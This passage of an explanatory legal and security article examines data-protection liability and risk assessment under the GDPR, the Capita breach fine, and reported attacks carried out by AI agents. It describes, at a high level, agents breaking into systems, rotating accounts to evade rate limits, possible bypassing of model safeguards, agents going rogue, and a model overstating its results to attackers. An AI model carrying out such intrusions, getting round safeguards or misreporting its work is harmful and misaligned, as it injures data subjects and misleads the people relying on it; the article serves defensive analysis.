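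The retailer also can't escape liability simply by blaming criminals. A controller must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm, for example because its failure had no causal link to the damage. This defence might work if the retailer had neglected its web server but a thief got the data by bribing an employee. It would be much harder to use for the multi-step attack through the web shop, because fixing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped that attack.

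Finally, fear of misuse can count as damage. A claimant still has to prove that she suffered it, and the national court must check that the fear is well founded in her circumstances. Small individual awards may add up to a large total. If 2,000 of the retailer's 200,000 customers each won what VB asked for, the retailer would owe them about €1 million.

*Cybercrime* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023) explains that the Bulgarian courts had to decide whether the tax agency's security had been good enough, but that the Court's interpretation of the GDPR binds courts throughout the EU. UK courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

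### What a written assessment is worth

After a breach, the retailer's assessment could help it at both stages of the Court's examination. A dated document shows which risks the retailer identified, how likely it thought they were, and why it chose some measures over others. Without one, the retailer would have to reconstruct its reasoning, and a judge might reasonably doubt that account.

But the assessment is only evidence, and a claimant can use it too. If it describes the path from the web shop to the database and the retailer did nothing, it proves that the retailer knew about it. If it rates each weakness as moderate but does not connect them, the claimant's expert could draw the missing attack graph and argue that the retailer had not properly identified the risk.

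If the retailer had calculated 0.16% by treating the four steps as independent, the same expert could also argue for 6.6%, which allows for a few capable attackers. The GDPR doesn't forbid assuming independence, but a judge who preferred the higher figure would then ask whether the retailer's measures were appropriate to that level of risk.

The retailer has to prove that its security was appropriate, so writing as little as possible is a poor strategy, even though a fuller assessment could later be used as proof of what the retailer knew. If the retailer admits to a weakness, explains why the repair will take three months and records what it is doing in the meantime, it has a case to make. Without written records, it would have to persuade a judge without being able to show that it ever considered the matter.

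Even an excellent assessment doesn't prove that the retailer followed it, so the retailer would also need records of what it did, such as when it installed updates, who had administrator rights, what its last penetration test found and how it responded. If the assessment calls for separate passwords but the administrator kept using a single one, a court would look at what the administrator did.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that national judges need not always obtain an expert's report on a controller's security, and must not treat one as automatically sufficient. A report may be unnecessary if, for example, an independent public authority has already reviewed that security. The Court said the review must be recent, because Article 24 requires controllers to keep their measures up to date.

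A regulator may also penalise a weak assessment in its own right. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35. Low ratings offer little protection if the regulator doubts the reasoning behind them.

### When AI makes a known chain cheap

Suppose the retailer identified the chain of attack steps leading to its database two years ago. It correctly judged that only a skilled human could carry them out and that no such person would bother with a furniture shop. Now an AI agent can do the work for a few hundred dollars. Neither the judgment in the Bulgarian case nor the GDPR specifies how soon the retailer has to respond. Article 35(11) requires a controller to review a DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk of the processing changes. Article 24 requires the controller to review and update the measures themselves where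 necessary.

The Court's two stages suggest that likelihood and the state of the art needn't change together. Likelihood, assessed in the first stage, depends partly on attackers, so it rises once enough of them can use the cheaper method, whether or not the retailer has heard of it. The state of the art, considered in the second stage, concerns protection. It changes when a new defence appears, such as an affordable AI agent that tests a firm's network overnight, but a new attack tool doesn't change it directly. The risk may therefore rise before better protection is available at a reasonable price. The retailer would then have to make better use of existing protection or hold less data.

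The controller's best argument is that the GDPR requires proportionate security and that risks look obvious after a breach. A furniture retailer with sixty staff can't reassess its network whenever a company releases an AI model. Laboratory results also don't translate directly into danger for such a firm, and if the results surprised even the UK AI Security Institute, it seems harsh to blame the retailer for not foreseeing them. Rewriting assessments would also take the IT manager away from repairs.

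A customer could reply that she bears the harm and had no say in the decision. The Court wanted controllers to do "everything in their power" to prevent unlawful processing, and "where necessary" in Article 24 doesn't promise them a grace period. She isn't relying on hindsight, because the retailer had already recorded the chain of attack steps, and only its estimate of how hard they were to carry out was out of date. The danger is no longer confined to laboratories, given that Spain's regulator has received a report of data theft by an AI agent. Public bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had also been warning all organisations, not just banks and power companies.

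The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator that fined Capita, has published the clearest statement of what a data protection regulator now expects. In its blog post of 14 May, *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the ICO warns that AI tools can rapidly scan systems, identify weaknesses and launch targeted attacks. It expects every organisation that stores or uses personal data to have the five technical controls of the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, controlled user access and protection against malware. It adds that these controls are not enough against AI-powered attacks, and that organisations need several layers of defence so that if one control fails, others contain the damage.

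Much of the ICO's advice applies to the retailer. The ICO wants users, systems and applications to have only the access they need, and the order service clearly has more. It recommends a second login check on all administrator accounts and warns that AI makes reused passwords more vulnerable. It also asks for monitoring of unusual logins and unexpected data transfers, regular penetration tests, and an incident plan that staff have rehearsed. Before relying on several layers of security, the retailer should check that the same attacker couldn't get past all of them.

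The post isn't law, even in the UK, and it doesn't specify how many days a firm has to install an update or when it must redo an assessment. A court elsewhere in Europe could ignore it. But it makes it hard for a controller to claim after May 2026 that nobody could have expected automated attacks. The ICO writes that "none of this is new", which helps the customer more than the retailer, because if separate passwords and limited rights were good practice before AI agents, the retailer can't easily use AI as an excuse for lacking them.

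US law on health data is slightly clearer about timing. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to make an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to electronic health data. Unlike a DPIA, this assessment is compulsory however low they think the risk is. They must also re-evaluate their security periodically and when environmental or operational changes affect it. Cheaper attacks seem to count as an environmental change, though this rule doesn't set a number of days either. It also covers risks to the data, whereas the GDPR covers risks to the people the data describe.

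A yearly review is a common compromise, and CNIL suggested one in 2015, with extra updates after any significant change. A yearly review alone would have been too infrequent in 2026. A retailer that reviewed its assessment in March would have finished a month before the UK institute first reported a completed range. By December, the hardest range had also been completed, and the retailer's next review would still have been three months away.

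It seems fairest to let the deadline depend on the repair. Once a credible public warning exists, a court could expect the retailer to change the database password within days and to reconsider the likelihood within weeks, since reconsidering it takes an afternoon and costs almost nothing. Dividing the network into separate parts might take months, and a retailer with a plan and a budget for it should be able to defend the delay, particularly if it moved its former customers' records offline in the meantime. No court has to accept this timetable, but it follows from the factors in Article 32, because cost can justify postponing an expensive measure but hardly a free one.

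The retailer could add a dated page to its assessment each time, without needing to rewrite the whole document. The page would record the news, the steps in the attack tree that have become easier, the new likelihood level and what the retailer decided to do. If it decided to do nothing, it should explain why the risk to customers was still acceptable, in terms a customer could understand.

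## The Capita breach: a chain judged by a regulator

On 15 October 2025, the ICO fined the British outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a March 2023 attack in which an attacker copied data on 6,656,037 people. Capita administers pensions and provides recruitment and other services for companies and public bodies. It had security policies, a team monitoring alerts and a large testing programme, and its testers had already reported the weakness that the attacker probably used. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) explains why this was not enough. The ICO does not attribute the attack to AI, and the attacker used tools that were already well known.

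### Nine days in March 2023

| Time | Event | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's computer downloads a malicious file | Getting in |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert | |
| 22 March, 12:21 | The attacker logs in with a domain administrator's account | Gaining rights |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Capita isolates the employee's computer | |
| 24 to 28 March | The attacker explores the network and spreads through it | Lateral movement |
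| 29 March, 17:26 | Data start to leave the network | Extracting data |
| 30 March | Most of the 975 GB leaves | Extracting data |
| 31 March, from 00:22 | The attacker deploys ransomware and resets passwords | Causing damage |

A domain is a group of computers and accounts that a company manages together, and a domain administrator can change almost anything in it. Capita isolated the first computer about 58 hours after the attacker got in. By then, the attacker had held a domain administrator account for more than two days and had installed software on other computers, so isolating one computer no longer made much difference. By 31 March, the attacker had some control over eight domains.

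One of the attacker's programs maps the relationships between accounts and looks for attack paths, so the attacker in effect had an attack graph of Capita's network.

Capita had later chances to stop the theft. On 28 March its staff noticed suspicious activity on three machines and took them offline. The next morning they declared a major incident, eight hours before any data left the network. But by then they were searching a very large network for an intruder with administrator rights. The ICO based its findings on the first alert, when only one computer was affected.

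### Administrators' accounts and unanswered alerts

Capita did not divide its administrators' accounts into tiers, although the NCSC had recommended this since 2018. Under tiering, an account works only on machines at its own level, so the accounts that control a whole domain never log in to an ordinary laptop. A login leaves traces of the account's password in the computer's memory, and an intruder who finds them may be able to pose as the account's owner. In this attack, the intruder took over an account that belonged to an automated service. Capita agreed that this account should not have been in use on employees' machines, but it lacked adequate controls to prevent this. Nobody could establish exactly how the attacker took over the account, though the ICO thought it was more likely than not through password traces.

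The other main failure was the slow response to alerts. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of high-priority alerts within an hour, but between November 2022 and March 2023 it managed only 19% to 29% each month. It often had one analyst on a shift, when three would have been typical for a company of its size. An assessor who relied on the target in Capita's policy would have expected it to miss the deadline for one alert in 20, but it missed about three in four. Senior managers knew that the team was struggling. They received a request for more money in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023.

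Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023* (2025) lists infringements of Articles 5(1)(f), 32(1)(b), 32(1)(d) and 32(2) of the UK GDPR. These cover the basic security principle, resilient systems, regular testing and taking account of the risks. The ICO fined the parent company, Capita plc, as a controller and Capita Pension Solutions, which held 5.7 million of the stolen records, as a processor. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, and Article 32 applies to both.

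To decide what "appropriate" security meant, the ICO used guidance from the NCSC and Microsoft, the international security standard ISO 27001, a NIST framework, a list of controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and MITRE ATT&CK. The ICO found against Capita even though the company held an ISO 27001 accreditation. ATT&CK isn't really something a company can comply with, and the ICO used it mostly to explain the attacker's tools and techniques.

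### Three warnings in separate reports

Capita carried out 139 penetration tests in the year before the attack. None covered the systems that the attacker stole data from, because those systems did not meet Capita's criteria for testing. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) states that Capita had tested such systems once, when it put them into service. In the notice, the ICO found that the affected units had apparently never had a penetration test. On either account, Capita was not testing them regularly.

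Testers in other parts of the company reported the lack of limits on domain administrators in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. They warned that an intruder on one machine could collect traces of an administrator's password and then control the whole domain. Capita later confirmed that the attacker's method was similar. The testers rated the risk as high in the January report and medium in the February report, which covered a different business unit. Capita completed the repair from the January report on 22 March, the day the attacker got in, but the repair from the February report was still outstanding.

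Each business unit managed its own tests, so a finding in one unit led at most to a repair in that unit. That is enough for a flaw in a program that only one unit uses, but not for a weakness that lets an attacker cross between units, because the attacker can start in any unit that hasn't fixed it. Rating flaws one at a time has the same drawback, but at Capita the findings were split among different managers, none of whom had a reason to write down the whole attack path.

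Capita told the ICO that "holistic analysis of pen test reports is not possible" because its business was "federated". The ICO replied that Capita's own policy required every unit to send its reports to a central security office, which was supposed to record the weaknesses and track the repairs. The ICO accepted that a single test of the entire network might not be feasible, but thought that the network's size and complexity made it more important to share the lessons of smaller tests. A company can therefore divide assessment between its units, but it remains responsible for combining the results.

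The ICO also found two failures to assess risk under Article 32(2). Capita had not considered whether a system held sensitive data, such as health or criminal records, when deciding what to test, although eight of the nine affected units held some. The ICO also thought a proper assessment would have led Capita to fix the understaffing of its alert team. In both cases, the ICO inferred that the assessment was poor from what Capita did or failed to do. Capita had to demonstrate its security, but it did not supply the latest internal security audits of the affected units when the ICO asked for them, and the ICO found no evidence that Capita had ever carried any out.

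### Capita's arguments

By June 2025, Capita accepted that its security had fallen short, but it still disputed much of the ICO's account. It argued that the one-hour target was an internal one, set deliberately high to motivate staff, and that the ICO had no right to enforce it. This objection is reasonable, because companies might set themselves easier targets if regulators use ambitious ones against them. The ICO answered that it had to consider the measures a company actually had, including internal ones. It also found that 16 other services that monitor networks for clients had targets for similar alerts ranging from 15 minutes to four hours, with an average of about 1 hour and 8 minutes, so Capita's target wasn't unusually strict. Capita's 58 hours far exceeded even the longest of these targets.

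Capita also disputed the claim that nothing had happened for 58 hours, saying that its software had stopped the malicious process automatically. The ICO pointed out that Capita had not mentioned this in its earlier answers. In any case, the process had already run long enough to download two more attack tools, and only a person could disconnect the computer.

Another explanation was that the team had faced an unusual number of alerts. High-priority alerts in March were twice their recent average, but the team had performed even worse in December and January, when there were fewer.

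Capita argued that the attacker could move between domains only where one trusted an account from another. The ICO agreed that the attacker never controlled the entire network, but still called the attacker's freedom of movement extensive, given the eight domains. Capita also pointed to its vulnerability scans, but the ICO did not accept these as a substitute for penetration tests. A scan can list outdated software on every machine without showing what an attacker could reach with a stolen administrator's account.

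Finally, Capita argued that the ICO had exaggerated the harm. The stolen files were so disorganised that specialists had needed seven months and up to 147 full-time workers to sort them. The ICO accepted that there was no evidence of significant actual harm, but noted that a thief doesn't need to identify all 6.6 million people before using some of the data. Some files were ordinary documents that anyone could read. Capita's argument will probably get weaker, since AI models can sort documents much more cheaply than 147 people.

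### Single controls or the whole path?

The ICO organised its findings by control, dealing with administrators' accounts first and alerts afterwards, but it considered the attacker's path when assessing what caused the theft. It found that if Capita had isolated the infected computer within one hour, or four at most, it would probably have contained the attack there. The attacker would then have been unable to exploit the lack of tiering or reach the data. The ICO penalised Capita for how far an intruder could get from one infected computer, and made no finding that Capita should have kept the malicious file out.

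As an attack tree, the theft is a single sequential AND node with four steps. Each X marks a control that could have cut the chain:

```
Copy personal data from Capita's network (all steps, in order)
├── 1. Get in through an employee's computer
│      X  Isolate the computer within about four hours
├── 2. Take over a domain administrator's account
│      X  Tiering: keep password traces off ordinary computers
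├── 3. Move to other machines and domains
│      X  Tiering: limit where a stolen account works
└── 4. Send the data out
```

The ransomware is not in the tree because the attacker had already taken the data by then.

The attack needed every step to succeed, so one effective control would have been enough to stop it, and the ICO could hold Capita responsible for lacking either one. Tiering appears twice in the tree because it makes it harder both to gain privileges and to move through the network. It doesn't make either impossible, so the X beside it is less certain than it looks.

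Capita had planned improvements to both controls but finished neither. Its system for controlling administrators' accounts was still being trialled, and it had approved the money for the alert team only two months before the attack. The two controls look unrelated because one concerns accounts and the other staffing. An assessor who estimated each control's chance of failing separately, then multiplied the two figures, could easily have overlooked a common cause such as a slow investment programme.

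The ICO asked whether Capita knew, or should have known, about a weakness that attackers could use to reach the data, and whether fixing it would have been reasonable. It did not estimate probabilities or draw an attack tree, and it did not criticise Capita for lacking one.

The ICO acknowledged that introducing tiering across a large network is complex and can be expensive. But Capita, with Microsoft's help, started to introduce it while recovering from the attack, and the ICO saw no practical reason why it couldn't have done so earlier. That is a little harsh, because a company in an emergency can interrupt its business in ways it normally wouldn't. Still, Capita received the first warning more than seven months before the attack, which was enough time to begin.

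### From £45 million to £14 million

| Stage | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of April 2025 | £25 million | £20 million | £45 million |
| New calculation, before checking proportionality | £32.9 million | £25.2 million | £58.1 million |
| After a 65% reduction for proportionality | £11.5 million | £8.8 million | £20.3 million |
| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million | £14 million |

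The new calculation started from the legal maximum for each company, which was 4% of the group's annual turnover for Capita plc and 2% for the pensions company. The ICO took 40% and 65% of these amounts, respectively, to reflect how serious the infringements were. It then reduced the amounts because Capita had helped the people affected, including with a year of credit monitoring, cooperated with other authorities and admitted liability. For Capita plc, it also added 5% because the parent company was responsible for security across the group.

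The ICO then made its largest reduction, cutting both fines by 65% for reasons that had little to do with security. It did so mainly because two companies in one group were being fined over the same facts, but also because of Capita's finances and its admission. The last reduction was for settling and agreeing not to appeal. The final fine is therefore a poor measure of how bad the ICO thought Capita's security was. At about £2.10 for each person whose data the attacker took, it is also a poor basis for estimating the harm to those people.

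Capita said it regretted the incident and had since "hugely strengthened" its security. It did not appeal, so no tribunal has examined the ICO's reasoning about the chain. An appeal would not necessarily have helped. Rose (2026), in *Law firm fails in appeal against £60k fine for major data breach*, reports that a tribunal upheld this much smaller fine and agreed that it should include an element of deterrence. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that the ICO took less enforcement action in 2025 than in 2024, but directed much more of it at private organisations and focused on security failings.

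### What a faster attacker would leave of the margin

The attacker needed 4 hours and 29 minutes to get from the first computer to an administrator's account. If Capita had met its target, it would have isolated the computer by 09:00, with 3 hours and 21 minutes to spare. Suppose that the alert still came at 08:00 but the attacker worked faster:

| Attacker's speed | Administrator's account by | If Capita isolates the computer at 09:00 |
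|---|---|---|
| As in 2023 | 12:21 | 3 hours 21 minutes early |
| Twice as fast | 10:06 | 1 hour 6 minutes early |
| Four times as fast | 08:59 | 1 minute late |
| Ten times as fast | 08:19 | 41 minutes late |

An attacker four times as fast would have used up the whole margin. These speeds are hypothetical, and we can't tell which is realistic from the times that AI agents achieved on simulated networks, because those times cover whole attacks rather than this one step. But the margin was already thin against human attackers. The ICO cites the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that attackers take 1 hour and 58 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another. At that pace, Capita would have had 50 minutes to spare, and even a team that met the target would have missed the deadline for one alert in 20.

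Hiring more analysts would have solved Capita's problem in 2023, but it would not be enough against an attacker ten times as fast. Of the 16 services the ICO compared, only those that respond within about 19 minutes would be in time. Software that disconnected the computer as soon as it raised the alert would act at 08:00, so an attacker would have to be more than 30 times as fast to beat it. Automatic isolation will sometimes cut off an employee who has done nothing wrong. This does little harm if the computer is a laptop, but more if it is a server that takes customers' orders.

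Tiering depends much less on speed. If an administrator's password has left no traces on a laptop, an agent won't find any there, however fast it searches. The agent could quickly look for another route to the same rights, but the defender doesn't have to act faster than the agent to close this one.

The legal standard may also become stricter as attackers get faster. The ICO acknowledged that no rule sets an exact response time. It judged Capita's response time partly by what other companies offered and partly by how quickly attackers move, and both can change even if the law doesn't.

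The furniture retailer's staff usually need three days to remove an intruder, which is longer than the 58 hours that counted against Capita. The ICO expects more from a company with Capita's resources, so the same delay would not automatically put the retailer in breach.

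## A data theft by an AI agent reported to Spain's regulator

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach in which the attacker had reportedly used an AI agent. According to the notification, the agent logged in to an organisation's system, found a flaw in an application, and used it to open invoices and change personal data. The AEPD has not said that anyone copied the data, though some press reports called the incident a theft.

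### The organisation's account and the AEPD's caution

The announcement, AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, is a blog post by the agency's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes. It describes the attack in two sentences. The agent searched "generic files" for vulnerabilities and logged in successfully. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own until it found one.

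Both sentences repeat what the organisation told the agency, which still has to analyse it. Pérez Bes therefore writes that an agent "habría" (is said to have) carried out the attack, using a Spanish verb form that marks hearsay. The next day, El Imparcial's wire report *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* stated this as fact. The original caution seems right, because a controller normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after discovering a breach and may have to do so before anyone has studied the logs properly.

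The AEPD confirms only that it received the notification and had never received one like it. The agency named neither the organisation nor the model (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*). Pérez Bes says only that it was a well-known language model, and adds that its use doesn't mean that anyone compromised its provider or that the provider built it for crime. No further findings seem to have become public by early December.

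Pérez Bes acknowledges that one notification is very little evidence of how common such attacks are. The agency received 788 breach notifications in March 2026, according to AEPD's *informe brechas marzo 2026* (2026). Some of those may also have involved agents that went unreported because the organisations did not recognise them.

### The Spanish attack as a chain

An ordinary assessment would probably have listed most of the steps, but rated them separately:

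| Step | Would an assessment list it? | Probable rating | Did the step before make it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search generic files | Perhaps not | Low severity | It came first |
| Log in | Yes, as unauthorised access | Moderate | Unclear |
| Find a flaw in the application | Yes | Low likelihood, because it takes an account | Yes |
| Change data and open invoices | Yes | High severity, low likelihood | Yes |

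The flaw in the application is the easiest step to underrate. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read and change all of an application's data scores 9.1 (Critical). If the attacker first needs an ordinary account, it scores 8.1 (High). These scores are illustrative, because the AEPD has not described the real flaw. But the lower score makes no sense for an attacker who has already logged in.

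It is less clear how the agent got its login. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, writes that searching the files enabled the agent to log in, but the Spanish text mentions the search and then the login without linking them. The files may have contained a password, as the furniture retailer's error report contains a maintenance login, or the attacker may have had a stolen password from the start.

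Suppose an assessor had given each of the four steps a 0.2 chance and multiplied them to get 0.0016. If the files contained a working password, and the flaw led directly to the data, then logging in and changing the data were both almost certain once the agent had got that far. The chance of completing the chain would be about

0.2 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04,

which is 25 times as high. Removing the password from the files would break this chain. But if the attacker had bought the password elsewhere, cleaning up the files would achieve nothing, and the organisation would need a second login check instead.

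An attack graph built from scanner data might have missed the path, especially if the organisation had written the application itself. With a stolen password and one unknown flaw in that application, the network's *k* would be only 1.

The case also exposes a gap in the retailer's assessment. Its attack tree covers copying the customer database, but the attacker in the Spanish case changed data, which the French regulator's method treats as a separate feared event. An attacker could divert goods by altering delivery addresses, or divert customers' payments by altering the bank details on invoices. Monitoring for large outgoing data transfers would detect neither. The retailer needs a second tree with "change customer records" at the top, although many of the steps below it would be the same.

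### What the AEPD wants risk analyses to include

Pérez Bes thinks AI makes known techniques faster, more adaptable and usable on a larger scale, which leaves less time to detect and contain them, but doesn't create new threats. El Imparcial reports four changes that he draws from this.

He wants risk analyses to name attacks that AI assists or carries out. He argues that a general entry for malware, phishing or unauthorised access is not enough, because automation can substantially change an incident's likelihood, speed and reach.

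An assessor following this advice would do better to go through each existing chain again with an agent as the assumed attacker than to add a row called "AI attack" to the list of threats. An AI agent mostly takes the same paths as a human attacker, so the new row would overlap with the old ones and leave their ratings outdated. When reassessing a chain, the retailer could record how many attempts it expects, how long an agent would need to get from a login to the data, and how many systems a single stolen account opens.

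The second change concerns response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow when an agent examines many systems at once and tries several ways in. Pérez Bes also wants organisations to pay more attention to accounts and digital keys, because an agent that obtains one with excessive rights can reach several services before anybody notices. He considers human supervision essential but wants it backed by detection and containment that work fast enough without it. The retailer falls short on all of this, since its staff take three days to remove an intruder and its order service runs with administrator rights.

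These recommendations come from a deputy director's blog post, so they aren't binding. But after a breach, the AEPD could reasonably ask why an assessment written since September 2026 doesn't mention AI.

Pérez Bes is concerned with agents that someone uses as a weapon. Muncaster contrasts the Spanish case with recent incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which agents went rogue. An assessor who starts by asking who would want to attack a furniture shop would overlook an agent that attacked it without being told to.

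### The shrinking exposure window

In *Offensive AI*, a more general article on the subject published on 28 September, the AEPD argues that language models used alone are still limited at producing sophisticated malware, but that agents can greatly increase what an experienced attacker can do. The agency considers the most important effect to be the "virtual disappearance" of the exposure window, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

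A firm's schedule for installing updates relies on that interval. Suppose the retailer installs updates every 30 days, and a fix is available as soon as a flaw becomes public. If attackers need 20 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, the retailer is exposed for an average of 1.7 days per flaw, because it has usually installed the fix before they are ready. If they need only one day, the average rises to 14 days on the same schedule. Weekly updates would reduce that to 2.6 days, but they would not help against a flaw that attackers discover before the software's maker does.

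The AEPD also writes that agents have cut the average time between first access and data extraction to minutes. That may be true of badly protected networks, but it is doubtful as an average. The fastest agent on the hardest British test network took more than five hours, and the fastest well-documented theft by agents took almost six.

The agency argues that AI analyses and exploits the weaknesses of a whole infrastructure rather than attacking an isolated vulnerability. Phillips and Swiler warned in 1998 that lists of separate flaws hide attacks that link them, but finding those links took an attacker a lot of skilled work.

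The AEPD uses an example from software development to show how much less such work now costs. A program crashed about once in a million runs, and for four to five years nobody on the team could explain why. An AI model then took apart a supplier's code library and traced the crash to a bug inside it. According to the account the AEPD quotes, a person could have done this, but it would have been "economically irrational to attempt". In an attack tree, work like this is a leaf that an assessor might cross out because it costs so much. Searching a supplier's code for a bug is similar to searching it for a flaw to exploit, but the example doesn't show that criminals are using AI this way.

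The AEPD sees older problems behind this, including outdated or undocumented systems, known but unfixed flaws, and failures by suppliers. It calls the result "insecure by design" and objects to the idea that users should have to keep patching it. Although the retailer can't rewrite the software it buys, it can identify and switch off old systems it no longer needs.

### Three better-documented attacks

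More is known about three other attacks, because the companies that investigated them published details:

| Attack | Work done without people | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 organisations, 2025 | 80% to 90% | Thousands of requests, often several per second | A few break-ins before Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Theft of login details from a hijacked cloud system, April to June 2026 | Most of the scanning and theft, but no published percentage | Under six hours | Thousands of stolen login details |
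| Attempt on Perplexity, October to November 2026 | Almost everything, but no published percentage | 48,000 requests in 13 minutes | No access to internal systems or customers' private data |

Anthropic found that its model Claude overstated its results in the spying campaign and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the attackers had a reason to check its work. An attacker who has to check every reported success saves less time than the 80% to 90% figure suggests.

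Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made the credential theft public on 8 September, but CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, and written instructions. A person had therefore chosen the target and written the plan. The agents fixed their own technical problems and kept changing the addresses they used. The accounts differ on whether the six hours include the break-in.

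No control seems to have stopped this theft in time. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the hijacked organisation's own addresses. The stolen login details belonged to third parties, whose assessments may well have treated connections from an established company as safe. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told The Hacker News that he expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

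The attack on Perplexity, an AI company, failed after about two weeks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 relay addresses. Perplexity limited the number of requests from each account, but the agent switched to a new account whenever it reached the limit. Because switching worked every time, limits on 40 accounts gave hardly more protection than a limit on one.

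A check on outgoing connections blocked one step of the attack. The agent tried to make Perplexity's server fetch information from internal addresses, which it disguised in several ways. Every attempt failed because the server checked the true destination at the moment it connected, and more disguises of this kind would have failed too.

The same operator reportedly obtained cloud login details at two other companies. If the agent was equally capable each time, differences in the companies' defences probably explain the different results.

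The attacker's goal at Perplexity also matters for estimating how many criminals will have strong AI. The agent was looking for login details that would let it use two of the latest AI models through Amazon Bedrock, which rents out access to models. The Hacker News reports that Google has also seen attackers run AI in their victims' cloud accounts, and that it suspects a China-linked group of setting up an open-weight model there to avoid monitoring by AI companies. The victim pays for this use, so a criminal's cost of running an agent, already low in the tests on simulated networks, could fall to almost nothing.

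The software that directs the agent can also be free. The Perplexity attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool. By 30 October, attackers were using similar tools often enough that Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, published advice on repairing the damage (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *ARTEX and Friends*, 2026).

### Reasons for doubt

Speed doesn't prove that an agent was at work, because ordinary scanning programs can also send thousands of requests a minute. Guessing the 28,000 addresses in the Perplexity attack took persistence more than intelligence. Investigators can also get the speed wrong. Anthropic first wrote that the spying group's AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

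Better evidence comes from the attackers' instructions and working files. In the Perplexity case, investigators found an exposed server with more than 10,000 files, including scripts and the working folders of live campaigns. Anthropic could examine how the attackers had used its model. Nobody has published anything comparable for the Spanish breach, and the claim that an agent carried it out still depends on the organisation's account.

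That organisation has an interest in how the attack looks, because a breach is easier to excuse if the attacker seems advanced. The other investigators, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, have interests too because they all sell AI products, and Perplexity's own agent platform first detected the attack. This is a reason to ask for evidence, but not to dismiss what they have published. Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse told Muncaster that there is "too much hype around AI capabilities". He also worried that the Spanish attacker had got past an advanced model's safeguards. The AEPD has not said this happened, and a well-known model could also be an open-weight one whose safeguards the attacker had removed.

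A sceptic could also argue that basic security would have been enough. One well-designed check stopped the agent at Perplexity, and a second login check might have stopped the agent in the Spanish case. Pérez Bes largely agrees about the remedies. He advises organisations to understand what they do with data, keep less of it, limit access, fix vulnerabilities, control their suppliers and prepare to respond to incidents.

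But many organisations lack some of these basics. The furniture retailer still has a web page that shows a maintenance login to anyone who triggers an error, and an agent that sends 48,000 requests in 13 minutes would probably trigger that error in the first few seconds.
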